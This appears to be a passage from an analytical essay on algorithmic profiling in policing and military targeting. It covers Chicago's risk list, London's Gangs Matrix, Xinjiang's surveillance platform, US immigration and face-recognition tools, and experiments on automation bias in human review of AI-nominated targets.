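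This is called a feedback loop. It requires that a high score lead to more police contact, that the contact lead to more arrests, and that the arrests raise the score. In Chicago, people on the list had more contact with officers than similar people did, and later versions were designed to use several kinds of arrest as inputs to the score. The evidence that the contact led to more arrests is weaker. People on the list were not significantly more likely to be arrested overall, and the increase in arrests for shootings did not come from extra contact. It may have come from detectives consulting the list, in which case the list led to arrests more directly.

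The loop also works only if someone recalculates the scores. Chicago did not do so for almost two and a half years, so new arrests could not raise anyone's score during that time, though the outdated scores were unfair for other reasons. The amount of distortion also depends on a score's inputs. Police records of drug offences depend heavily on whom officers search, but the model also counted whether a person had been shot, and gunshot wounds are much harder to overlook.

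### London's Gangs Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police used software to rank people on its Gangs Violence Matrix, but officers chose whom to include. The force set up the Matrix in 2012, after riots that politicians had blamed partly on gangs. Officers could add someone they had identified as a gang member if reliable intelligence from more than one source corroborated this. An automated "harm score" then rated each person red, amber or green, based on arrests, convictions and intelligence about violence or access to weapons.

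Amnesty International's *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018) reports that the Matrix held 3,806 people in October 2017, of whom fewer than 5 per cent were red and 64 per cent green. Forty per cent had a harm score of zero, meaning that the police had no charges or intelligence linking them to violence in the past two years. The youngest person was 12. A police commander said that people with zero scores were in a gang but had not been drawn into its violence. That is a coherent reason to keep their names if the aim is to help them, but the police also used the Matrix to decide whom to stop and search. For that purpose, people with a score of zero were listed because of whom they were thought to associate with.

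Amnesty International argues that many of the signs officers relied on were simply part of urban youth culture. In 2016, 78 per cent of those listed were black, compared with 13 per cent of Londoners and 27 per cent of the people police had identified as responsible for serious youth violence. The second comparison is more informative but imperfect, because youth violence here means violence against people under 20, which is not the same as gang violence, and because the police had also decided whom to identify as responsible for it. Even so, a nearly threefold gap is hard to explain by differences in definition alone.

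Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepted in *Information Commissioner's investigation into the Metropolitan Police Service's Gangs Matrix* (2018) that the database had a valid purpose but found serious breaches of data protection law. The Matrix did not always distinguish victims of crime from offenders. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people who no longer met the criteria. The police shared the data with councils, housing associations and schools, so people on the list could lose services that had nothing to do with crime. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice* reports that the regulator also found no assessment of the effect on equality, and that the police removed 374 people from the database.

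In 2022 the civil liberties group Liberty brought a legal challenge to the Gangs Matrix on behalf of a musician and a campaign group. Before the case reached court, the police agreed to redesign the Matrix, and they removed more than 1,100 people from it, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*. They stopped using it in February 2024. Liberty's *Harms of Gangs Matrix set to be repeated, groups warn* (2024) says the challenge forced the police to concede that the Matrix was unlawful.

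The Metropolitan Police defended the Matrix as a tool that saved lives, citing a Mayor's Office analysis of 7,000 people who had been on it. These people's recorded offences rose before they were added, fell sharply while they were on the list, and kept falling, but more slowly, after they were removed. They also became victims less often. This is evidence against a runaway feedback loop, which should have driven recorded offences up after listing.

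The Mayor's Office analysis is much weaker evidence that the Matrix prevented violence. Officers tend to add people when their offending is at its worst, and offending usually declines after a peak, whatever the police do. Some people also go to prison, and others grow out of crime. In Chicago, violence had also already been falling, and a comparison group showed that the list made no measurable difference. The Mayor's Office analysis, as the police describe it, had no comparison group.

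The replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, scores people on particular offences. Ffrench's organisation was one of the claimants against the old system. Ffrench and Whitfield acknowledge that the new one is more systematic, that people stay on it for a limited time and that the police do not share it with other agencies, but they call it discriminatory because 67 per cent of the people on it are black. The police have not explained that figure, and it is not enough on its own to establish whether the tool misjudges individuals, reproduces earlier policing or reflects who commits the offences it counts.

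### A platform for a whole population

Police in Chicago scored people they had arrested, and police in London listed people they suspected, but the authorities in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, collect data on everyone. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live there, and credible estimates put the number held in "political education" camps at up to one million. The police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones and computers, and officials' visits to people's homes.

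A Berlin security company reverse-engineered a copy of the platform's mobile app for Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Officials use the app to enter personal details, down to the colour of a car and a person's height in centimetres, and to report things they find suspicious. Through the app, the platform also sends them to investigate people whose behaviour departs from what it treats as normal, such as someone who uses too much electricity, carries a phone registered in another name or leaves their home district without permission. The app marks 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and lists "not socializing with neighbors" as a warning sign.

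Most of these criteria do not mention religion or ethnicity. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had apparently flagged and officials then sent to camps between 2016 and 2018. One woman, "Ms. T", was detained for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Researchers called the number, and her sister answered. Other people were detained for studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off their phones or travelling to another city. One reason given was being born after the 1980s and generally untrustworthy.

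The researchers are confident that everyone on the list is Uyghur. Uyghurs make up 80 per cent of residents in the part of Aksu the list seems to come from. If officials had selected people without regard to ethnicity, roughly 400 of the 2,000 should have belonged to other groups. Ethnicity must therefore have affected who ended up on the list, whether through the platform's settings, the officials who evaluated each person or the way someone compiled the list. The source is anonymous, but the authentication was fairly thorough. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on the list, and 14 of the 27 Chinese mobile numbers led to accounts on the messaging service WeChat, most of which appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu.

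The Chinese government says it is fighting separatism, terrorism and extremism. There had been real violence in Xinjiang, including the bombing of a market in the regional capital in 2014. In 2019 the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. It describes the camps as vocational training centres, as Oudtshoorn Courant's *Big data turbocharged repression in China's Xinjiang* (2020) reports, and says its technology targets criminals "with precision".

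The Aksu list is strong evidence against the claim of precision. Terrorism or extremism is the listed reason for about 200 of the more than 2,000 detentions. About four fifths of those 200 people were on the list because they were related to someone else. The authorities accused the remaining 40 or so of downloading or sharing extremist material themselves, but the list contains no accusation that any of them planned or committed violence. Even if all these accusations were true, the platform was mostly finding people who were not terrorists.

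Review by officials did not offer much protection either, although their behaviour changed over time. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that arrest quotas led his colleagues to detain people at random, including drunkards and people who argued in the neighbourhood, and accuse them of extremism. Later, officials rarely marked anyone as suspicious. If the system had lost track of a villager, they asked him whether he had been working in his fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that nothing was wrong. There were too many checks to do properly, and the officials were tired of them.

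Both practices were careless, but the first filled the camps and the second kept people out of them. Officials were not simply deferring to the platform in either period. During the first, they were meeting a quota set by their superiors, and the app also scored them on how well they completed their tasks. No court or prosecutor appears to have examined the detentions. Xinjiang is the clearest case of a state treating a people as a class, and the policy came from the government. The platform let the government apply that policy to millions of people and attach a specific reason to each detention, such as a phone call timed to the second.

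### Immigration enforcement in the United States

American immigration officers have acquired tools that combine some of the same functions, and courts and the press can examine these tools. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests people for deportation, gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for a platform called ImmigrationOS. According to the contract documents, one of the platform's purposes is to help officers select and prioritise people for arrest. In January 2026 the technology news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows possible targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be correct.

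That score concerns where a person lives, not whether he is deportable, and someone with a final removal order is on the map because of his own case. The risk of treating people as a class arises when officers choose an area because it has many pins, since they then meet many people there who are not on the map. 404 Media reported an ICE officer's testimony that the tool helped to find areas with many pins.

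Courts partly determine when officers may stop someone. In July 2025 a federal judge barred agents in the Los Angeles area from stopping people solely because of their apparent ethnicity, their Spanish or accented English, their type of work or their presence at places such as car washes. In September the Supreme Court suspended that order while the case continued. The majority gave no reasons. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that ethnicity could not justify a stop by itself but could be a relevant factor alongside others. Three justices dissented. The features listed in the judge's order all describe groups, and agents could observe them without software.

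An agent who has stopped someone can use Mobile Fortify, an app that compares a photograph of the person's face with government records. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, which an officer could trust over a birth certificate. The Department of Homeland Security says the app uses a deliberately high threshold for matches. But 404 Media reported court testimony from Oregon that agents scanned one woman twice and received two different names. If Thompson described the policy accurately, it removes the main safeguard against such errors, because an officer may disregard the proof of citizenship that a citizen is carrying.

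### Wrongful arrests after a face match

Police more often use face recognition after a crime. An officer submits a still from a camera, and the software measures the face, compares it with millions of stored photographs and returns the most similar ones. It usually returns candidates even if the offender is not in the database. Most police policies therefore treat a match as a lead that officers must corroborate before they arrest anyone.

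In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The Michigan State Police had matched a poor image from the shop's camera to an old driving-licence photograph of him. Detroit detectives then showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the recording, and she picked out Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

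The contractor's choice added almost no evidence, although it looked like corroboration. The software had searched a huge collection for someone who resembled the man in the recording. Anyone who compares that person with five others chosen in the ordinary way is likely to pick him, whether or not he is guilty.

A wider Washington Post investigation, published in January 2025, found detailed records of face recognition use at only 23 police departments. Of these, 15 had arrested people after a software match with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. The newspaper also counted at least eight people nationwide whom police had wrongly arrested after a match, and found that basic checks of alibis, tattoos or fingerprints would have cleared most of them.

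More cases have emerged since. That August, The New York Times reported that New York police had arrested Trevis Williams in April after the software matched him and a witness identified him. He was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described, and his phone's location put him miles away. These counts are minimums, because most departments do not publish how often they use the software and many defendants never learn that it played a part. For the same reasons, nobody can calculate what share of matches lead to a wrongful arrest.

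Experiments help explain why a second look can fail. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked more than 300 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw a label stating that a computer or another person had judged the pair to be the same or different. The labels moved the volunteers' ratings by about one step on the response scale. Volunteers with labels were still examining the faces, since they could tell matching from non-matching pairs as well as volunteers without labels, but the labels changed how much similarity they required before calling two faces a match.

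The effect was about as large when the label supposedly came from a human, so special trust in machines does not explain it. The effect suggests a simple remedy, which is to have the reviewer compare the faces before learning the software's conclusion. However, the volunteers were not detectives, and nobody's liberty depended on their answers.

A false match is ordinarily a mistake about one person's identity. The police were looking for an individual thief and wrongly believed he was Robert Williams. This differs from detaining someone because people like him tend to be thieves. A false match can still reflect class treatment, for example if the software makes more false matches for some groups, raising their members' risk of arrest. Tests by the American standards agency NIST in 2019 found that many algorithms falsely matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as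 white faces, though the best algorithms had much smaller differences. Seven of the eight people in the Washington Post's count were black.

Officers can also accept a match because the person fits a general type. When police arrest a man whose height is eight inches off the suspect's description, they may be relying on little more than "a black man with a beard." They would then be treating him as a member of a class, whatever the software's error rate. We cannot tell from the reported cases how often this happens, because an officer who is careless about everybody's alibi would make some of the same arrests.

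### The case for these tools

Face recognition helps police solve crimes. James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, wrote in 2019 that detectives had submitted 7,024 requests in 2018, obtained possible matches in 1,851 cases and made 998 arrests. Some of those arrests may have been mistaken, and detectives might have found some of the suspects anyway, but the software very likely contributed something.

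Matching can also be very precise when the police search for a short list of people. London's police use cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. For the year to September 2025, they reported scanning more than three million faces, making 962 arrests and receiving ten false alerts out of about 2,000. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned black people, which is a troubling proportion, but the numbers are far too small to estimate an error rate. An officer can also check the person's appearance and ask for identification before making an arrest. A low error rate does not answer critics who object to scanning three million people to find 2,000, because their objection is to the surveillance.

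Prediction may work better for places than for people. Mohler (2015) reports field trials in which an algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a police analyst did, and patrols that followed it reduced crime by 7.4 per cent on average. Saunders and colleagues point out that developers of the software were among the paper's authors, and cite another trial of predictions about places that found no reduction in crime. Although these forecasts don't list anyone by name, they send more officers to the same streets, where residents may experience the added policing much as a listed person would.

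The most serious defence of the software compares it with what officers do without it. Between 2004 and 2012, New York police stopped people 4.4 million times under a policy known as stop and frisk. The judge who ruled against the city in 2013 found that more than 80 per cent of those stopped were black or Hispanic and that 88 per cent of the stops led to neither an arrest nor a summons. Officers ticked "furtive movements" as a reason on 42 per cent of the stop forms. They found a weapon in 1.5 per cent of their searches for weapons.

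These officers were already treating people as a class, and they used vaguer criteria than most algorithms do. Software could improve on this record if it led officers to stop fewer people for better reasons. It is also easier to inspect than an officer's idea of a furtive movement. Inspectors in Chicago could list the model's inputs and show that it counted arrests without convictions. But this comparison assumes that software replaces the officer's suspicion. In Chicago, officers added the score to their own beliefs about gangs, and in London, police scored people they already suspected.

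### Current rules

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on an assessment of their personality. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. The rule is close to the American requirement of individual suspicion, but it applies to the prediction itself as well as to the search or arrest that may follow.

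It is less clear how much the ban would have changed in the cases above. Chicago's first model used only links between people, which looks like the kind of profiling the law is meant to ban. But it predicted victims rather than killers, so it might have fallen outside the ban despite the way officers used it. The later versions, which also predicted offenders, would have been easier to challenge. In London, the police could have argued that corroborated intelligence about each person satisfied the exception. The word "solely" could exempt any system to which officers add some facts of their own, and courts will have to decide how many facts are enough.

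Other police uses, such as tools that assess the reliability of evidence, count as high-risk under the Act. Their developers and users will have to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The ban on prediction from profiling alone already applies.

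The United States has no comparable federal law, and the most detailed rules have come from cities, states and lawsuits. Robert Williams's settlement with Detroit in June 2024 forbids police to arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or to show a witness a matched person's photograph unless independent evidence already connects that person to the crime. The second rule addresses what went wrong in his case, where a match led police to show his photograph to a witness, whose identification they then treated as corroboration. The city also agreed to train officers on the technology's higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

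## Do human reviewers check each person?

Suppose an army has five reviewers who each work eight hours a day. They have 24 minutes for each nomination if there are 100 a day, but only 72 seconds if there are 2,000. Nobody has relaxed the rules or told the reviewers to hurry, but someone who used to read a whole file and call a colleague about it now has time only for a summary. The army would need 100 reviewers to spend 24 minutes on each of the 2,000 nominations.

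What the reviewers check matters as much as how long they take. In another invented example, 100 out of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and 90 of the 100 people wrongly nominated are men. If the reviewers confirm only that each target is male, they remove ten errors, and the share of wrong names falls from 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent (90 of 990). At 20 seconds a name, the time one Israeli officer reported, this takes about five and a half hours, or 33 minutes for each error caught. A human has now approved all 990 names, so a commander may trust the list more although it has hardly improved.

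A proper check takes much longer. If it takes 24 minutes per person and catches 80 of the 100 errors, the five reviewers need ten working days to get through the list, which is five hours of work for each error they catch. Five hours is little time to spend on saving a person's life, but an office that measures its output in targets will count those hours as a loss.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

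Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, partly because the same warning sign is then weaker evidence of an error. Suppose an oddity in a file, such as a phone whose overnight location varies between two addresses, appears in 80 per cent of wrong nominations and 20 per cent of right ones. If half of all nominations are wrong, a nomination with this oddity is 80 per cent likely to be wrong, and most reviewers would reject it. The likelihood falls to 31 per cent if one nomination in ten is wrong, and to 4 per cent if one in a hundred is wrong.

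A reviewer who asks whether a nomination is probably right will approve it in the last two cases. The reasoning is sound, but it answers the wrong question, because the law of war gives the person the benefit of the doubt. It is hard to argue that a 31 per cent chance of having the wrong man leaves no doubt.

Reviewers also become less attentive as they approve nominations, perhaps fifty in a row, without finding a fault, because they learn that checking rarely reveals one. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more errors through over-reliance when a machine was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. That finding is about constant versus varying accuracy, so it only indirectly supports the claim that reviewers become less attentive when errors are rare.

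A more accurate system can still leave fewer errors even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If a system makes 100 errors and reviewers catch half, 50 remain. If a better system makes ten and reviewers catch one, nine remain. The better system saves 41 people, but it makes the human check nearly useless, and an army that relies on that check to catch half the errors will be mistaken.

### Too much trust and too little

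Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. People show it when they act on wrong advice or fail to act because the machine gave no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's recommendation even when it is reliable.

Relying too much on automation and wrongly overriding it have both led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot batteries killed three airmen from their own side. The automated tracking and identification systems had failed, and the crews' organisation habitually left the automatic settings on. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as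 a civilian aircraft, but the crew overrode the system under extreme stress.

The Vincennes case shows that distrust of machines does not always protect civilians. A reviewer who doubts the software may save a man it has marked for attack, but may also cause the deaths of people in an aircraft or building it has identified as civilian.

### A robot that gave random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated a drone mission to test how readily people defer to a machine when deciding whether to kill. At each of 12 destinations, participants saw eight aerial photographs in succession, for 0.65 seconds each. Every photograph was marked with a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had shown. A robot gave its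 opinion, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

The researchers tried to make participants take the task seriously by showing them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and by telling them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes. It actually could not read the images, and the researchers had programmed it to disagree with participants in half of the trials, regardless of the right answer. Participants did not learn during the task whether they or the robot had been right.

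The first experiment used 135 students, some of whom met a life-sized humanoid robot and others a projection of it. The second used 423 Americans online.

| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

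The lower accuracy applies only to the half of trials in which the robot disagreed. Almost nobody changed an answer in the other half, so accuracy over the whole mission fell less, to roughly 63 per cent for the students and 53 per cent for the online participants.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their minds in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid and 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. This result is relevant to military software, which looks much more like the text box. Participants were also harder to persuade to kill than to spare, since they changed their minds less often if they had first seen civilians.

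Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people are strongly disposed to overtrust unreliable AI. They find it striking that participants did not become suspicious of a robot that disagreed with them half the time. But many participants had no good way to detect the problem. Someone who knew she was right 70 per cent of the time would expect a robot with 90 per cent accuracy to agree with her in about two trials out of three, so agreement in only half of them would be a clue. Someone who thought she was right only 55 per cent of the time would expect the same robot to agree in 54 per cent of trials, which nobody can distinguish from 50 per cent in a dozen trials. The participants were closer to the second case, since their average confidence in their first answers was about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100.

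Taking advice is reasonable for someone in that position. The mistake was to assume that the robot was competent, and participants who rated it more intelligent deferred to it more often. Students who changed their answers were no more confident afterwards than before, at about 48 out of 100, which suggests that many yielded without being convinced.

Holbrook's experiment had no human adviser, so it does not show that people trust machines more than each other. In the face-matching experiment, a label had about the same effect whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person. Holbrook's results also weaken the case for the remedy suggested by that experiment, having reviewers decide before they see the software's conclusion. Holbrook's participants did that, and most still deferred. A first judgment is probably a weak safeguard if the reviewer cannot go back and check the evidence.

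### Aircraft, civilians and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In Russia and China they surveyed only city dwellers. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

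After five practice rounds with feedback, respondents judged ten aircraft under a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then made a suggestion, and respondents could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether the adviser had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it.

In the study, people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to think they understand a subject but not enough to see its difficulties.

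The middle of the curve is worrying for an army because a short introductory course might turn wary soldiers into overconfident ones. But the researchers measured people's existing background in AI rather than assigning it, so the curve cannot show what a course would do. The measure was also rather loose. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the factual questions about AI correctly, and a high score came mostly from having heard about AI and used it.

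In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where all the features needed for an answer were visible, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only the rounds in which it was wrong, and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

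Skill may explain part of the gap. The civilians got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, while the cadets got 77 per cent. People who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. But the gap remained after the adjustment, which included practice scores, so skill probably does not explain all of it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, in 44.4 per cent of trials for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the civilians. They interpret this as widespread algorithm aversion, but the figures are probably much too high. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about 44 per cent of all rounds, so they would have received advice in roughly 520 of the easier ones. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 trials, so the count seems to include rounds in which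 the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

A sounder finding is that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. This is roughly how an army would want its officers to behave. But the cadets might not behave this way in a targeting office. They were volunteers who earned a little course credit for about 12 minutes' work, and they could see the wings and tail for themselves.

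### Labels on a screen

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested a simpler kind of help for the Australian Army. In 2024 they asked participants to decide whether to shoot or hold fire in simulated battlefield scenes. Some scenes came with software that detects, tracks and labels items on the screen, for example as a person or a vehicle. In straightforward scenes, where participants were confident in what they saw, the labels did not significantly affect their choices.

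The researchers suggest that both the fears and the hopes about such software may be premature. But the label "person" adds little for someone who can already see a person, and it doesn't show whether he is a fighter. A study that finds no significant effect may also have missed a small one. An earlier simulation study from the Australian Army Research Centre also led its researchers to question the usual assumption that people always give some weight to data from an AI.

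### Israeli soldiers and a replica of a real system

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, comes closest to the situation reported from Gaza. Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech reconstructed the interface and functions of a military's decision-support system for targeting. They then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

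In simulated scenarios, participants assessed intelligence about a target, supplied by either human analysts or an AI system, and decided whether to approve a strike. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description written before the experiments, did not predict which source officers would favor. They might defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer people because they worried about the AI's limits and about who would answer for its errors.

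In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more likely to approve a strike if the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

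This result matters because legal and ethical writers often assume that automation bias affects targeting. Shereshevsky complains that they have repeated the assumption so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom, although few cite evidence from military decisions. His experiments had far more military participants than the West Point study, and his participants judged strikes instead of aircraft silhouettes. But he warns that his is a single study with clear limitations.

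Comparing two approval rates doesn't show whether either is too high. Suppose participants approve 80 per cent of the strikes based on human intelligence and 70 per cent of those based on the AI's. They trust the AI less than they trust the human analysts, but if only 60 per cent of its nominations are sound, they still trust it more than its accuracy warrants, which is automation bias by the usual definition. They may also trust the human analysts too much.

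A lower approval rate is not evidence of checking either. A reviewer who dislikes computers can reject an AI's nomination without checking the person nominated. To measure checking, researchers would have to include nominations they know are wrong and count how many the participants catch. Shereshevsky's summary and the paper's abstract describe a comparison of willingness to approve, and neither gives the size of the gap.

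The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) drew attention to the study in a blog post, *AI for Military Support*, and an anonymous reader summarised some of the paper's tables in a comment. Men, political conservatives and participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary reportedly also approved more strikes. This summary needs checking against the tables, but the point about vengefulness would matter a good deal for Gaza.

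### When explanations raise approval

According to the abstract that Schneier reprinted, features that explained the AI's recommendation reduced algorithm aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations". The commenter on his blog wrote that the second experiment's scenarios included three pieces of source data. This would help because an officer who sees the intelligence behind a recommendation can judge it, rather than having to trust the system blindly or refuse.

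Explanations can close the gap without protecting civilians. In an invented case with 900 right nominations and 100 wrong ones, officers who see no explanation approve 70 per cent of both kinds. An explanation that raises approval of both kinds to 85 per cent adds 135 right targets and 15 wrong ones. A better explanation might raise approval of the right ones to 85 per cent and cut approval of the wrong ones to 30 per cent, so that 40 fewer people die by mistake than with no explanation. Officers trust the AI more on average in both cases, and researchers could tell the two apart only by running an experiment with known errors.

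Some explanations are likely to be of the first kind. For example, a man might borrow a phone from his brother, who is a militant. The system's explanation lists three facts: the phone belongs to three suspicious chat groups, travels at night and has changed its SIM card twice. All three are true, but none is about the man carrying the phone. They count against him only on the unexamined assumption that the phone is his. Even a careful reviewer may treat them as three separate pieces of evidence and become more confident in the same mistake.

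Research outside the military gives some support to this worry. A review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make users think critically about a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. It would help the man with the borrowed phone more if the reviewer had to use a source other than the phone to establish who was carrying it.

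### Can the experiments be squared with the reports from Gaza?

The experiments appear to contradict each other even before Gaza comes in.

| Study | Participants | Could they check the advice? | AI compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students and 423 online participants | Only from memory | No other adviser | Most gave way to random advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | Yes, in the easier rounds | A human analyst | Cadets seldom followed wrong advice |
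| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | People in simulated battlefield scenes | Yes, by looking | No AI | No significant effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Only from the intelligence supplied | Human analysts | More approval on a human's word, until fuller information closed the gap |

Much of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Holbrook and colleagues compared people's trust in the robot with its accuracy and found that people trusted it too much. The Israeli researchers compared trust in an AI with trust in human analysts and found that people trusted the AI less. People could easily defer too much to a machine and even more to a colleague. The cadets and the Australian participants could see for themselves, so they needed little advice from anyone.

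Officers can be wary of an AI and still approve its nominations quickly if a superior has decided that the list is good enough. Officers who spoke to +972 Magazine about Gaza described such a decision, made after a sample check had found Lavender to be 90 per cent accurate. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if an army instructs its staff through its procedures to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with a bias in the individual operator.

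Other parts are much harder to reconcile. The Israeli participants hesitated most over AI-based strikes with high collateral damage, and also when they had little information. The officers in Gaza described strikes on junior militants that were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians and were approved after a check mainly of the target's sex. The experiment's findings imply that reviewers should have hesitated over such strikes. Either the officers exaggerated, or something in the war overrode the reluctance that the experiment measured.

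RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* reports that the IDF says it aims for a "complete match" between the Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike, whereas the media describe an analyst who merely confirms the target. Requiring a match is a demanding test if the analyst reaches a conclusion separately, but if he has already seen the machine's answer, Holbrook's results suggest that many matches will occur simply because people defer to the machine.

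### What might have overridden the reluctance?

A commenter on Schneier's blog wondered whether the soldiers reacted differently because they knew that researchers were studying them. Observation could explain a low overall approval rate more easily than it explains the gap between groups that Shereshevsky describes. The Haifa project description mentions reports about AI targeting in Gaza, so participants could have known that such systems were controversial and wanted to appear careful. But a gap between groups suggests that each participant saw only one kind of source, and someone who wants to look careful in front of a researcher would be cautious about human intelligence too.

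The choice of task is a more serious problem for the other experiments. An aircraft can be identified by the shape of its tail, and each photograph in Holbrook's study had carried one of two symbols. Membership of an armed group has no such visible mark. A reviewer of Lavender's nominations could not see the answer for himself, so in this respect he was closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets.

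Experiments with aircraft and symbols also cannot show whether a person's ethnicity affects how reviewers treat the software's advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants on algorithmic advice in public administration. Participants overrode the advice when other evidence contradicted it, so they showed no general automation bias. But they followed it selectively when it matched ethnic stereotypes. If reviewers of military targets do the same, they would catch the software's errors about people who seem harmless to them and approve its errors about people from groups they already suspect. An average rate of deference would not reveal this difference. This kind of failure is the most relevant to treating people as a class, because the reviewer would be judging people by category after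 the software had already done so.

If vengefulness raises approval of strikes, as the commenter's summary says, a soldier soon after 7 October 2023 might have approved nearly every nomination, whether it came from a human or an AI. Suppose calm officers approve 60 per cent of human nominations and 50 per cent of an AI's, and vengefulness raises these to 97 and 95 per cent. The officers would still favour human nominations, but that preference would spare few people.

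Anger may also have made the machine more attractive. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* quotes press interviews in which an officer who had used Lavender expressed more faith in a "statistical mechanism" than in a grieving soldier. The officer said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The Israeli participants in the experiment showed the reverse. The officer's view makes some sense as a judgment about colleagues in mourning, but only the calculation was cold. Angry people could still choose the threshold and the number of civilians a strike might kill.

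Time pressure, the most obvious explanation, is only a partial one. Horowitz and Kahn treat it as well established that tight time limits make automation bias more likely, but the cadets followed few wrong suggestions even with only seconds for each aircraft. Seconds were enough because the evidence was in the picture. A reviewer with 20 seconds cannot read a long intelligence file, so he has to approve or reject without checking. Lack of time does not explain why he approves, since he could reject just as quickly. In Gaza, by the officers' account, their superiors wanted more targets, and that made approval the safe choice for a reviewer's career.

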